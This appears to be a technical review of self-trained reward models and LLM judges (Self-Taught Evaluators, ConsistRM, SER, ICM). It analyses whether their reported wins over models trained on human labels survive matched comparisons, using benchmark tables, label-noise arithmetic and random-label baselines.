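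Outside information still enters through the training data and some of the seed models. Fan and colleagues trained on the higher-quality subsets of two public collections, FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, and they do not explain who or what graded the pages. Two of their four seed models were base versions of Llama, and the other two were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

They also used scores on RewardBench v2, a labelled benchmark, to compare batch sizes, datasets and ways of splitting text, and reported the peak gain during training for each. With text split only at sentence boundaries, the peak gains were 4.6 points on mathematics, 1.7 on safety and 3.5 on the remaining subsets, but only 0.8 on the overall average. At any one checkpoint, the average gain cannot be smaller than every subset's gain, so these peaks must come from different checkpoints, which a developer without labels could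 not have found.

The table shows what each method's developers disclose about the eight entry points. "Image captions" refers to the method of Li and colleagues.

| Entry point | Self-Taught Evaluators | ConsistRM | Web documents | Image captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Not disclosed | Includes synthetic data for the Qwen3 seeds | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Post-training of the seed | Instruction training by Meta | Distillation from larger models for the Qwen3 seeds | None for two seeds, instruction training for two | Instruction training, with distillation for the smaller models |
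| Prompts | Human-written, sorted by Mixtral | From HelpSteer3 | Openings of text chunks | Images and prompts paired with captions |
| Answers | Mixtral, at least at first | From HelpSteer3, authors not disclosed | Endings of text chunks | Human captions and edited copies |
| Labels | Set by construction, with Mixtral's judgments in round one | The model's own verdicts | True ending preferred | Original caption preferred |
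| Filters | Verdict must match the constructed label | Human labels, plus an embedding model to rank critiques | Quality grades, source not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Judging instructions | Prompt from MT-Bench and RewardBench | Human-written prompt | None | None |
| Checkpoint and settings | Held-out set, source of labels not disclosed | Not disclosed | Design choices and peak gains from RewardBench v2 | Layer chosen on Multimodal RewardBench |

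### Supervision inherited through the seed

All four methods inherit something from their seeds. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts against a claim of self-training, but it mostly does not matter when comparing two models trained from the same seed. Both started with whatever Meta's annotators taught Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so that teaching alone cannot explain why one performed better. The same is true of ConsistRM's filter if the supervised comparator also trained on the filtered data, as Liang and colleagues' description suggests. It is true of Mixtral's judgments only if Mixtral also wrote the first reasoning for the judge trained on HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues say they used "the same approach" for that judge but do not name the model.

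Sharing a seed does not guarantee that the result holds for other seeds, however, since the value of self-made labels can depend on the seed. A comparison on Llama-3-70B-Instruct can show that further human labels were unnecessary for that model, but not that a reward model can do without any human supervision.

There is a practical case for ignoring what the seed inherited. A developer who already has a post-trained model wants to know whether to pay for more labels, and the money spent on the earlier ones is gone either way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies learning systems by what people must keep supplying during learning. Its five-level ladder runs from human judgment of each example to a loop in which models and their tasks develop together. The ladder "does not imply the absence of human-originated objectives,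 data, tools, or environments", and the paper states that it does not measure how much human knowledge a system contains.

This definition of "without further human labels" is sensible, but researchers also hope to use self-training in fields where human labels are scarce or people cannot judge the answers. In such fields, the seed may not have inherited reliable judgments to build on. The cost argument is also weaker when developers need a new seed, because they may have to pay for its post-training labels again.

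Li and colleagues' method is an extreme case of inheritance. With a 2-billion-parameter seed, they train just 2,048 parameters and leave the rest unchanged, so nearly all of the reward model's knowledge of images and language comes from the seed. With the 32-billion-parameter seed, the trained scorer averaged 59.9% on MMRB2, a test with both text and images, while the unmodified seed scored 64.6% when prompted to act as a judge. Self-training produced a scorer that needs less compute but uses less of the seed's existing ability.

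Applying one method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would be the most direct way to measure the seed's contribution. Fan and colleagues come closest, since they used both kinds of seed. Their best reward model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their base seeds were Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the better result could come from the seed's instruction training, its size or its pretraining.

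## Matching the comparator trained on human labels

Two reward models can start from the same seed model and still differ in how many rounds of training they get, whether they write verdicts or output scores, which answer pairs they learn from and how many labels they see. Any of these differences can change a benchmark score by as much as the leads that papers on self-training report. *Self-Taught Evaluators* reports a 2.7-point lead over a judge trained on human labels, but its self-trained judge had five rounds of training, compared with one for the human-label judge.

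### Equal rounds of training

Wang and colleagues also trained the HelpSteer2 judge for more rounds, four in all, and report the results in a separate table. The two series are much closer when compared side by side. The last column shows the gap recovered, measured from the seed's 75.4%.

| Round | Self-trained judge | HelpSteer2 judge | Difference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | −1.7 | 83% |
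| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | −0.3 | 97% |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 104% |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | +0.7 | 106% |
| 5 | 88.3 | not reported | | |

The judge trained on HelpSteer2's human labels is ahead after one round and barely ahead after two, and the self-trained judge leads from the third round on. Its largest lead after the same number of rounds is 0.7 points. The self-trained judge's best result is 1.3 points above the HelpSteer2 judge's best, but it had one more round. The extra round may not matter much, since the HelpSteer2 judge had stopped improving by its fourth.

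More rounds help the HelpSteer2 judge, even though its human labels stay the same, because the reasoning it trains on changes. After the first round, this human-supervised judge also learns from reasoning that its predecessor wrote, so its rise from 85.6% to 87.0% needed no new human input. A better judge also finds a correct verdict for more pairs, which enlarges the training set. Comparing a self-trained judge after five rounds with a human-supervised judge after one therefore credits self-made labels with gains that extra rounds also bring to human labels.

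Wang and colleagues also combined the two sources. They trained a judge on HelpSteer2, had it write the judgments for their constructed pairs, and trained the seed model on those. The new judge scored 87.0%. If the HelpSteer2 training counts as a round, this beats two rounds on either source alone (86.0% and 86.3%). One final round lowered the score to 86.6%. They conclude that starting from human labels does not clearly beat constructed pairs alone. The final scores support this, but a developer who can run only two rounds would have gained about a point from the human labels.

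### Judges and scalar models

The strongest HelpSteer2 comparator in the paper is the scalar reward model trained by Nvidia, at 88.8%. Wang and colleagues took this score from the RewardBench leaderboard. Whether the final self-trained judge "matches" human supervision depends on which HelpSteer2 model it is compared with.

| Comparator trained on HelpSteer2 | Score | Gap recovered by the self-trained judge (88.3) |
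|---|---|---|
| Judge, one round | 85.6 | 126% |
| Judge, three or four rounds | 87.0 | 111% |
| Scalar model | 88.8 | 96% |

The 96% figure only loosely fits the definition of gap recovered. The seed's 75.4% is its accuracy when prompted to act as a judge, but a scalar model doesn't start at that accuracy because its scoring layer is new and untrained. Nvidia also used its own training settings. The 96% figure is still a reason for caution about the other two, because it shows that training on HelpSteer2's labels can produce a higher score than the HelpSteer2 judge reached.

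Wang and colleagues report no results for a scalar model trained on their constructed pairs. That comparison would show whether the labels or the model's form made the difference, and the result could go either way. Because the worse answers respond to an altered instruction, a scalar model might learn to score little besides relevance to the prompt. A judge has to write out a comparison, which may push it to learn something more general.

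Unlike scalar models, judges can also take a majority vote over several sampled verdicts at test time. Voting over 32 verdicts raised the self-trained judge to 88.7%, almost level with the scalar model, but took 32 times the computation. (This is the third-round judge's score in the paper's text but the fifth-round judge's in its table.) The HelpSteer2 judge has no reported score with voting. Scores also depend on the order of the answers. The final self-trained judge scored 85.5% when the better answer always came first and 91.1% when it always came second, which average to its reported 88.3%. With random orders it scored between 88.3% and 88.9%. A fair comparison would test both judges in the same orders, because the choice of random order alone can change the score by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the largest lead at equal rounds.

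*IsoVRBench* (2026) compares two reward models for generated video that have the same backbone (Qwen2-VL-2B), size and architecture. The self-labelled model learns from pairs whose labels come from deliberate interventions, with no human preferences, while the comparator, VideoReward, learned from human preferences. The self-labelled model scores 3.8 points higher than VideoReward on one benchmark and 1.7, 2.0 and 5.2 points lower on three others. The benchmark it wins includes two video generators that were absent from VideoReward's training data, and VideoReward underrates both, which plausibly explains the win.

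### Different pairs, different strengths

The self-trained judge had about twice as many prompts as the HelpSteer2 judge had annotations, so comparing the two after the same number of rounds does not match the amount of training. Wang and colleagues do not report a run with equal numbers of pairs.

They did mix the two sources, in a single round, and the scores follow no obvious order. Two constructed pairs for every human-labelled one gave 83.3%, and five to one gave 85.8%. Equal parts gave 84.2%, while human labels alone gave 85.6%. If a change in the mixture can move the score by 2.5 points in no consistent direction, a 2.7-point difference between two single training runs is weak evidence about their labels. (A later section deals with sampling error.)

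The averages also hide large differences between RewardBench's four groups of test items.

| Group | Seed | Self-trained judge, round 5 | HelpSteer2 judge, round 1 | HelpSteer2 judge, round 4 | HelpSteer2 scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
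| Average | 75.4 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 88.8 |

The overall score is a plain average of the four groups, so each group contributes a quarter of its difference. Against the one-round HelpSteer2 judge, Chat Hard adds 3.6 points to the self-trained judge's lead and Safety adds 0.7, while Reasoning subtracts 1.4 and Chat subtracts 0.1. The lead depends on Chat Hard. Without that group, the self-trained judge would average 89.7%, behind both the one-round HelpSteer2 judge (90.8%) and the four-round one (90.3%).

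On Reasoning, self-training recovered only 30% of what one round on human labels gained, and 20% of what the scalar model gained, even though Wang and colleagues had selected the training prompts for reasoning. Those prompts may have included little of the mathematics and code that RewardBench's Reasoning group tests, because Mixtral sorted prompts using a list with separate entries for coding, mathematical reasoning, and knowledge and reasoning. The way they built the pairs may also matter, since each constructed worse answer was a good answer to a different question, while a wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually addresses the right question but contains errors. A side experiment fits this second explanation. It used pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by sampling solutions and checking them against the known answers. One round on those pairs brought Reasoning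 to 83.0%, against 81.6% for the WildChat reasoning prompts, though the overall score was 4.2 points lower.

More rounds of self-training did not close the gap either. The judge scored 83.9% on Reasoning after its third round, then fell to 81.0% after its fifth, while its Chat Hard score rose from 79.1% to 84.2%. A developer who wants a judge for mathematics would do better to stop after round three or use HelpSteer2.

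The two judges saw different prompts and different answers, so the pairs themselves, rather than the labels, could explain why human labels did better on reasoning and constructed labels did better on hard chat. Labelling the same pairs both ways would rule this out. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses this design with 155,577 pairs that people had labelled on a public chatbot-comparison site. A language model acting as judge relabelled them and agreed with the human labels 68.12% of the time. One comparison trains both reward models on the same number of examples, to isolate the effect of the noisier labels. Another uses more of the cheaper model labels than human labels, as would happen in practice. The paper selects the checkpoint for every method with the same 100 examples, so this step favours neither side. The labeller is a separate judge, not the reward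 model itself, but the design would also work for self-made labels.

### ConsistRM and its second reward

ConsistRM comes closer to a matched comparison. Liang and colleagues train both reward models from the same Qwen3 seed with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, apparently on the same filtered pairs from HelpSteer3. The human-supervised model gets its rewards from the dataset's labels, while the self-trained model gets two rewards of its own.

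The answer reward is higher for outputs whose verdict matches a pseudo-label. Each of the eight current verdicts counts as −1 if it picks the first answer and +1 if it picks the second. Their average is added to the average of the pair's earlier labels, and the sign of the sum is the pseudo-label. If the sum is zero, no output receives a reward. An output in the wrong format receives −5.

The memory makes labels hard to reverse. Suppose the earlier pseudo-labels for a pair are all +1, so their average is +1. Even if all eight new verdicts are −1, the sum is 0, and the pair is left out of that round. A single round therefore can't reverse such a label, whether the label is right or wrong. On balance, the memory seems to help. Liang and colleagues report that the pseudo-labels agreed with the human ones 80.25% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. The starting figure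 is surprisingly high, given that their filter had removed every pair on which all eight of the seed's verdicts were right.

The critique reward applies to the written reasoning. An embedding model turns each of the eight critiques into a vector, and the method ranks each critique by its similarity to the others. An output receives a bonus of 0.1 if its verdict matches the pseudo-label and its critique ranks near the top.

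A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect even when the answer reward is 1, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of outputs. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label and four critiques earn the bonus. Four outputs then have a reward of 1.1 and four have 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the scaled rewards are +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong verdicts, and no bonus, also produces +1 and −1. The critique reward can therefore push the model as hard on a unanimous pair, where the answer reward alone gives no signal, as the answer reward does on an evenly split pair.

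This matters because the main comparison changes both the labels and the critique reward. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores over five benchmarks. The untrained seed scores 70.9%.

| Source of labels | Answer reward only | Answer and critique rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 72.5 | not reported |
| Self-made | 72.2 | 73.5 |

Liang and colleagues compare 73.5% with 72.5% and attribute the difference to self-training. The left-hand column isolates the effect of the labels, and human labels score 0.3 points higher there. In the bottom row, the critique reward adds 1.3 points. If it added as much to human labels, the missing model, which combines the two, would score 73.8% and beat ConsistRM. The critique reward would also work with the human label in place of the pseudo-label.

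An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to testing the missing combination of human labels and the critique reward. To find out how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, Liang and colleagues removed every training example whose pseudo-label disagreed with the human label, then retrained the model with the critique reward. The retrained model averaged 73.3%, compared with 73.5% for ConsistRM and 72.5% for the model trained on human labels without the critique reward. This suggests that the critique reward accounts for most of ConsistRM's lead. However, training on the filtered data is not the same as training on all the human labels, because filtering also removes the pairs on which the human label would have corrected the model, and those may be the pairs where human labels are most valuable.

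On the smaller Qwen3-4B, self-made labels alone beat human labels by 0.5 points. The seed model averages 68.6%. Human labels raise this to 69.8%, self-made labels alone to 70.3%, and self-made labels with the critique reward to 71.0%. Across the two models, the label sources perform almost equally well, which is more interesting than a one-point win because self-made labels cost nothing to annotate. Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, where ConsistRM beat human labels by 1.3 and 1.6 points, but they report no run with self-made labels alone for either model.

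The design of the critique reward affected scores more than the source of the labels did. The 4B model averaged 68.2% across RewardBench and JudgeBench with ConsistRM, and 66.7% with no critique reward. The average fell to 65.8% when critiques in the least similar half also earned a bonus, and to about 65.5% when the bonus depended on the model's confidence in its own words. With either of these changes, the self-trained model roughly tied with the one trained on human labels, which scored 65.6%, even though the self-labelling method was unchanged.

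The size of the lead also varies across benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, most of it comes from leads of 2.3 points on PPE Preference and 1.5 on JudgeBench, and the two reward models are within 0.2 points of each other on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On Qwen3-4B, nearly all of it comes from a five-point lead on JudgeBench. Small differences on single benchmarks deserve little weight, because two tables in the paper give different scores for the same 8B model on three of the five benchmarks. The scores differ by as much as a point, though the overall average is the same in both tables.

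The comparator's training method also needs to match. When Liang and colleagues used HelpSteer3's labels for supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the 8B model averaged 70.7% and the 4B model 67.8%, both below their seed models. Against that comparator, ConsistRM would have led the models trained on human labels by about three points. *J1* (2025) isolates the effect of method by training its judge on the same synthetic pairs as an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, but with online reinforcement learning instead of direct preference optimisation, an offline method. In the scores that Liang and colleagues list for the 8B versions, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.7% on RewardBench and from 30.2% to 42.0% on JudgeBench. The 2.7-point gain on RewardBench equals the lead that Wang and colleagues' self-trained judge had over the one trained on human labels.

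### Starting from a share of the human labels

SER, the method in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, starts from 15% of the human labels instead of none. In each self-training loop, the reward model scores every answer in the unlabelled pairs between 0 and 1, and Huang and colleagues then select pairs that it can label with some confidence.

The method first looks for pairs with one good and one bad answer, where one score is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If there are enough of these (600, for example, on HH-RLHF), the model trains on them. If there are too few, the method looks for pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. Scores of 0.62 and 0.40 pass the first test, while 0.92 and 0.58 fail it but pass the second. If neither kind is common enough, training stops. The newly labelled pairs join those from the previous loop, and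 the model retrains with a loss that penalises it when the chosen answer does not outscore the rejected one by a set margin. Most of the reported runs take three loops. The first adds the most accuracy, 4.5 points on average, and the second adds the least.

Huang and colleagues' proof that accuracy never falls from one loop to the next is invalid. It assumes that the first model beats chance and that confident labels are right more than half the time. Labels that are 51% accurate satisfy the second assumption, but training on them can make a 70% accurate model worse. In their own results, the second loop lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback.

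The experiments, which cover three base models on four datasets, are better evidence. In 5 of the 12 cases, SER beat the same base model trained on every label, and on average it scored 0.3 points lower. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so only nine of the cases involve human labels, and SER won four of those. SER fell short by 1.1 points on average with Llama 2 13B, the largest base model, and came out about even with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of labelled data. This is only a guess, because the experiments include one model of each size, all from different families, but if it held at larger scales, self-training would be less competitive there.

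The 15% figure understates the human input. Before any reward modelling, Huang and colleagues fine-tune the base model on answers that annotators preferred, using 30% of the dataset. Another 65% is for reward modelling, and SER uses the human labels on 15% of that portion. SER therefore uses human preferences from about 40% of the dataset (30% + 0.15 × 65%), while the full-label comparator uses them from 95%. The comparison is fair because both start from the same fine-tuned model. But the reduction in human labels over the whole process is 58%, not 85%, unless the developer already has good answers to fine-tune on.

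The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of labels. On the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 15% of the reward-modelling data is about 11,500 pairs. StackOverflow is far larger (3 million pairs in the paper's text, 31 million entries in its table), so 15% is at least 290,000. This probably explains why Llama 3 8B gained nothing there from the remaining 85% of the labels.

### Accuracy at different label budgets

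If a comparison uses only one amount of human-labeled data, the same method can look essential or useless depending on that amount. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, by He and colleagues, has the most useful data on this, because it reports how Llama 3 8B performs when trained only on human labels, for several amounts of labeled data.

| Labelled pairs | RewardBench, labels only | RewardBench, labels and self-training |
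|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.99 | not reported |
| 43,750 (one-sixteenth) | 68.83 | 84.19 |
| 175,000 (one-quarter) | 83.72 | not reported |
| 700,000 (all) | 86.21 | not reported |

Starting from one-sixteenth of the labels, self-training recovered 88% of the gap to full supervision. Adding 131,250 labels, a fifth of the 656,250 missing, would have recovered 86% without any self-training (third row). Self-training was therefore equivalent to adding slightly more than 131,250 labels, which is still a large saving. The other 525,000 labels add only 2.5 points, so matching full supervision here is easier than it sounds.

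He and colleagues explain that they started with one-sixteenth of the labels because starting with one-quarter would have left little room for improvement. This is a reasonable choice for showing that the method works, but the size of the 15-point gain is partly a result of it. If they had started with one-quarter, even a perfect substitute for the remaining labels could have gained only 2.5 points.

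The choice of starting point matters less if researchers plot two curves. One curve, A(n), shows the accuracy after training on n human labels. The other, S(n), shows the accuracy after adding self-training to the same n labels. The vertical distance between them, S(n) − A(n), is the accuracy that self-training adds. The horizontal distance, m − n, is the number of labels it saves, where m is the larger number of labels at which A(m) = S(n). A developer can multiply this saving by the price of a label and compare the result with the cost of the extra computation.

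The comparison needs both S(n) and A(n). He and colleagues plot S(n) for Gemma-2B after one round of self-training, with budgets from one-sixteenth of the labels to all of them. Accuracy rises steadily, and with half the labels it nearly matches full supervision. But the plot omits A(n), so a reader can't tell whether half the labels would have been enough without self-training. SER's result with 60% of the labels on HH-RLHF also lacks A(n).

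Which method does better can also depend on the number of human labels. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet, the models trained on unsupervised labels beat those trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average but lost to those trained on 5,000. A study that tested only one of these amounts would have reported a clear winner.

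## When the human labels are noisy and the seed model already knows the answer

The quality of the human labels matters as well as their number, and so does the seed model's existing ability. In the best-known result for Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, Llama models trained on their own labels predicted people's preferences better than Llama models trained on human labels. Label quality and the seed model's ability both affect this result.

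### How ICM chooses its labels

ICM starts from a pretrained model with no post-training and a set of unlabelled claims. For preference data, each claim has the form "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the label is True or False. To score a set of labels D, the method removes each label in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. Adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set:

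P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

A second term, I(D), counts contradictions between labels. It counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search rejected too many labels. They did not need labelled data to make this choice.

They illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same probability.

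| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | αP(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top row is correct, and the next row is its exact reverse. Both are free of contradictions, so logical consistency alone can't distinguish them. The correct row scores higher only because the pretrained model already associates harmlessness with honesty and working code.

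The bottom row scores highest, although its labels are useless. A model given three claims marked True will readily predict True for a fourth, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found many contradictions when they only maximised U, so the search also repairs them directly. When they removed the consistency rules on Alpaca, the preference dataset they used, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

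Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question with 2,000 claims, so ICM builds the set up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, usually an unlabelled one that has a logical connection to a labelled one, and gives it the label the model finds more probable. It can also pick a claim it has already labelled, which lets it correct old mistakes.
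3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines as the search goes on.

A new label with probability 0.9 adds 50 × log 0.9, or about −5.3, to the score. If the label makes none of the others easier to predict, ICM accepts it 59% of the time at the start and less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. The search therefore accepts more labels that lower the score early on, when most of its labels are guesses. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

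Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in such a method is already in the pretrained model. They study the joint probability of the whole set of labels, which is closely related to P(D), and prove that a search of this kind has the best worst-case guarantee when the model's prior expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They did not compare this measure experimentally with other ways of penalising implausible labels.

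ICM's score differs from the joint probability, which matters for the reversed row. Suppose a model gives 76% probability to claims 2 and 4 both being True, 16% to both being False, and 4% to each mixed case. The joint probability of the correct pair is then 4.75 times that of the reversed pair. ICM instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 for the correct pair and 0.8 × 0.8 for the reversed one, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Two wrong labels can raise each other's scores because ICM doesn't account for how implausible they were to begin with.

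### Which human labels it beat

The Alpaca experiment used 2,048 training examples and 933 test examples. Averaged over three runs, the Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the one fine-tuned on human labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels did no better than training on human labels. But the human training labels were less reliable than the test labels, because each came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority view of four.

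Aggregation makes a large difference when annotators make independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth annotator leaves the accuracy of the majority label at 78.4%, the same as with three. Dropping the tied items raises it to 88.6% but discards about a quarter of the data. Wen and colleagues do not explain how they treated ties.

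A reward model trained on labels that are 70% accurate can be more than 70% accurate. If the labeling mistakes are random, training averages them out across examples, much as voting averages them out within a single example. With 2,048 annotations, a developer could therefore label 2,048 examples once each, or label about 683 examples three times each and take the majority vote. It isn't obvious which would train the better model. Neither voting nor training removes mistakes that most annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers.

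Noise in the test labels may well also make the experiment understate how much better ICM's labels were than single annotations. If the test labels are 78.4% accurate and their errors are unrelated to the models' own, even a perfect model would score 78.4%, and every true difference in accuracy would shrink to 57% of its size. The measured lead of 2.5 points would then correspond to a true lead of about 4.4 points.

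On Alpaca, ICM predicted a group's preferences better than did training on about 2,000 crowdsourced labels, each from a single annotator. The test labels were also human judgments, so this does not show that ICM beat human judgment. For the other tasks, the fine-tuning results include models trained on gold labels, the benchmark's reference answers, but for Alpaca the only human-label comparison is with single-annotator labels. The models trained on gold labels scored slightly higher than ICM, with 78.1% against 77.0% on judging solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 92.0% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA.

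Results on moral judgments show a similar pattern. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to two collections of crowdsourced judgments. On Norm Bank, which covers a broad range of everyday moral views, fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for three of four models. On ETHICS, whose creators kept only items on which annotators largely agreed, ICM's labels matched human labels on most tasks but did not generally beat them. Filtering by agreement can remove much of the label noise. For example, if independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, keeping only items on which at least four of five agree discards 44% of the items and leaves labels that are 94% accurate.

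Label quality is only one possible reason for the difference, because filtering also removes ambiguous items. The comparison is also unmatched, since Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the human labels and base models on ICM's. ICM improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less on the task that involves comparing two texts, as reward models do. Accuracy rose from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian task, where the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant, compared with 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, where it judges whether a single act was wrong.

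ICM's labels worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random errors, so a general tolerance for noise probably doesn't explain ICM's success. Alpaca's human labels, which each came from a single annotator, may have had the same disadvantage as the labels with random errors if annotators disagreed unpredictably.

### What random labels can do

A pretrained model with no further training can score misleadingly low, because it only continues text. When it is given a claim and the words "I think this claim is", the word it predicts next may not be a judgment of the claim. A few worked examples fix this, and their labels don't have to be correct.

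In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, one of ICM's developers, tested which of ICM's components account for its performance. For their simplest baseline, they put a few training claims in the prompt, randomly labelled half of them True and half False, and then asked the model about a test claim. Across the three main datasets, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer.

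Bootstrapping and a consistency step added most of the rest. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next. The consistency step makes the predictions consistent with each other after each round. For instance, if the model finds "A is better" more plausible than "B is better", the step marks the first as True and the second as False.

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
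|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For the fine-tuning column, Shrivastava and colleagues had each method label training examples in batches of 512 and fine-tuned the model on each batch in turn. ICM's elaborate search adds very little to the simple combination. The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues used for Claude is close to this combination and never calculates U(D). Production examples are too long for thousands to fit in one prompt, so they split the data into parts, fine-tuned on all but one part, relabelled the part left out, and resolved contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction.

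Results on GSM8K show why a comparison needs a random-label baseline. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random labels brought accuracy to about 61%, some 10 points above prompting without examples, and gold labels brought it to about 68%. Only 7 of the 17 points gained with gold labels therefore depended on the labels being right. A self-labelling method that scored 66% would recover 88% of the 17-point gain, but 71% of the part that depends on correct labels. Random labels alone would recover 59% of the full gain and, by definition, none of that part.

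The problem is worse on Alpaca, where a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of the best result from gold-labelled examples. If label sources are compared by prompting on this dataset, they will all appear to match, whatever their quality. Fine-tuning on Alpaca is a little more informative, since the human labels did worse than ICM's. But Shrivastava and colleagues almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels using only the untrained model's own predictions, after making them consistent.

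The untrained score also depends on details of the prompt. The prompt format in ICM's published code ended with a space. Llama models normally process a word and the space before it as one token, so a space at the end of the prompt makes them more likely to predict a number next. Removing the space improved scores slightly for prompting without examples and more for prompting with random labels. The same flaw may have lowered ICM's reported scores, which Shrivastava and colleagues copied from the original paper, so their results are not a fair comparison of ICM with the simple methods.

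They copied the ICM scores because they could not reproduce them. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling a batch of 256 examples. ICM's developers confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers reported similar trouble. An unsupervised method could not have stopped at the peak, because finding the peak requires true labels. Wen and colleagues, however, report that one of them independently replicated the findings with different code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Running ICM on those 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, because each new label requires predicting the existing labels again. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

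Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA relies on the benchmark's answers. To count as consistent, two responses to the same question must get the same label if their true labels match and different labels if they don't. One question asks for the largest European city that does not host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. These four must share a label under the rule, so once the model rejects London, consistency requires it to reject the other three. The reported 90.9% therefore includes some help from gold labels. Alpaca's rule does not have this flaw, because two opposite rankings conflict regardless of which is right.

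In one ICM test, the model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the man's. Five recruited annotators scored 60% on test examples and 53.8% on the 48 training examples, while ICM reached about 80%, about the same as training on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Shrivastava and colleagues found that random labels, which sometimes help, made accuracy worse on this test. They also found that the seed model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with the 65% reported in the original paper. By that figure, the seed model was already 15 points ahead of the annotators before any training on the task, and self-labelling added about five more.

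### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method, based on an imagined person who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers made sure that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". They labelled that poem as the better one. When they instructed ICM, running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to judge which poem in each pair was better, it did no better than chance.

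The search may have worked as intended, since labels based on rhythm or imagery could be coherent and still agree with the sun rule only half the time. Searching for coherent labels can find a standard that the model already holds, but it can't determine whose standard to use when people would apply different ones. The theory of Qiu and colleagues implies the same thing, since a model has no reason to expect a rule about the sun.

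Many developers have preferences such as a house style, a legal restriction on medical advice, or a particular customer's taste for short answers. These are as hard for an outsider to guess as a preference for poems that mention the sun. A comparison on Alpaca gives no information about them because it tests general helpfulness and harmlessness, which pretraining text discusses at length.

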